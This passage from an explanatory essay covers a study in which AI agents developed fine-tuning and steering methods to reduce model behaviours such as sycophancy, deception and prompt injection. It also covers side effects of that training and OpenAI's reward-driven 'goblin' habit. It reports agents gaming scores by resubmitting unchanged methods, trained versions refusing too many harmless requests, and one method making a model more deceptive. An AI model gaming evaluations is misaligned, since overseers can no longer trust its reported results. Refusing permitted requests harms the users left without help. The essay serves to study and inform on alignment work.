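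For each benchmark, they measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the method closed:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the fractions of each gap closed, which favours methods that improve every benchmark. A method that closes 64% of one gap and 16% of another scores 32%, while one that improves only one benchmark scores zero.

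The agents found methods that reduced all ten behaviours. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for exploiting flaws in a reward. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations with Petri, an automated auditing tool, the trained models behaved better than the originals in almost every comparison.

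The agents also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven behaviours for which they had proposed methods. The agents had an advantage in this comparison, because the researchers could not revise their proposals, while each winning agent method was the best of roughly 150.

In a more ambitious test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 examples, it closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 had used the same kind of audit to improve its data, so this result is weaker evidence of general improvement than the tests on unseen benchmarks.

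### How much the agents used the network's internals

Most of the agents' methods trained the model on better examples without examining how it worked. Of the 1,601 proposed methods, 24% used *activation steering*, which adds or removes a direction in the model's activations. For jailbreaks, the agents combined fine-tuning with edits to a direction associated with refusing requests.

Steering was far more common against sycophancy, appearing in 74% of the methods in the main run. Most of these methods, including the winning one, pushed the model's activations away from a sycophantic direction, collected its improved answers, and trained the unsteered model to imitate them.

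Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy run with restrictions on the training methods.

| Methods allowed | Largest share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on any permitted data | 4.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on public data only | 6.0% |
| Fine-tuning on any permitted data, plus training to match a frozen copy of the model | 18.7% |
| Any method, including steering | 26.4% |

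Most of the improvement came from changing the training objective. Steering probably accounts for much of the last step, but the unrestricted run also allowed other techniques, such as reinforcement learning, and the researchers ran each version only once.

Steering requires access to a model's activations but very little understanding of them. An agent can find a useful direction by comparing activations on two sets of examples, without knowing which weights produce it or what else it affects. The study is therefore good evidence that developers can correct a behaviour without understanding its mechanism, provided they can measure the behaviour easily and try many methods. The lender can do neither for mistaken refusals, because it can't observe them.

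### Side effects of fine-tuning

Reducing one behaviour can make others worse, so Chen and colleagues also had agents work on ten safety problems at once in two larger models. They scored each trained version with a Petri audit and rejected any that refused harmless requests more often than the original model, lost general ability, or became significantly worse on any of the ten problems.

| | 32-billion-parameter model | 72-billion-parameter model |
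|---|---|---|
| Versions scored | 340 | 227 |
| Rejected | 73 | 90 |
| Rejected at least partly for refusing harmless requests | 69 | 84 |
| Best score among accepted versions | 21.6 | 38.7 |
| Best score among rejected versions | 48.0 | 54.4 |

The agents rarely made one safety problem worse while fixing another. Only two versions of the smaller model, and none of the larger, became significantly worse on any of the ten problems. The main drawback was reduced helpfulness. In both models, the versions with the highest safety scores refused too many harmless requests, and the four highest-scoring versions of the larger model also became worse at grade-school arithmetic.

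The researchers caught these side effects because they had decided in advance to measure them. They point out that accepted methods may have damaged abilities they didn't test. Nobody can prove that such damage is absent, although we could for the repaired loan tree.

### Correcting a behaviour and removing its cause

A model can also pass every test of a behaviour while the fault remains. Suppose the lender tests the failed repair of the loan network on recent applicants, none of whom had all three of a missed payment, low debt and a guarantor. All the decisions are right, but the lender will still wrongly refuse the next applicant who has all three.

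Chen and colleagues compared benchmark rankings with behaviour in Petri's simulated conversations, where a lower score is safer.

| | Original model | Lowest-ranked method | 10th percentile | Near the middle | Top-ranked method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

*Prompt injection* means following instructions hidden in the text or data that a model is processing. For both behaviours, methods near the middle of the ranking did much better than those near the bottom, but the top method did little or no better than the middle one. The lowest-ranked method for deception slightly improved the benchmark scores but made the model more deceptive in conversation. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods for each behaviour. They suggest several possible explanations, including limits on how much such small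 models can improve.

The agents also sometimes tried to raise a score without improving the model. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, where agents most often resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier result. None of these attempts became a reported method. But *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) warns that automated research could contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent intends to deceive. Developers would then be confident that they had fixed a model when they hadn't. This danger is greatest for tasks whose results people can't easily judge, whereas Chen and colleagues chose problems with established benchmarks.

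A less serious fault at OpenAI shows how a behaviour can return when its cause remains. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT 175% more often. Months later, OpenAI noticed that a "Nerdy" personality setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

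OpenAI's researchers then compared training outputs that contained these words with outputs on the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward for the Nerdy personality was higher for outputs with the creature words. OpenAI had applied this reward only in the Nerdy setting, but mentions of goblins had increased at nearly the same relative rate in other responses. OpenAI suspects that the habit also spread when it used the model's own outputs as training examples.

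OpenAI traced the fault to a reward signal without reading any weights, which is further evidence that developers can learn from an opaque model's mistakes, though the search took months. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. Mentions increased again in GPT-5.5, which never had that personality, because its training had started before OpenAI found the cause and its training examples contained many of the same words.

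OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, which addresses the cause. For GPT-5.5 in its coding tool, Codex, it added an instruction not to mention goblins. The instruction corrects the behaviour but leaves the tendency in the weights. OpenAI has published a command that lets users remove the instruction so that the model mentions goblins again.
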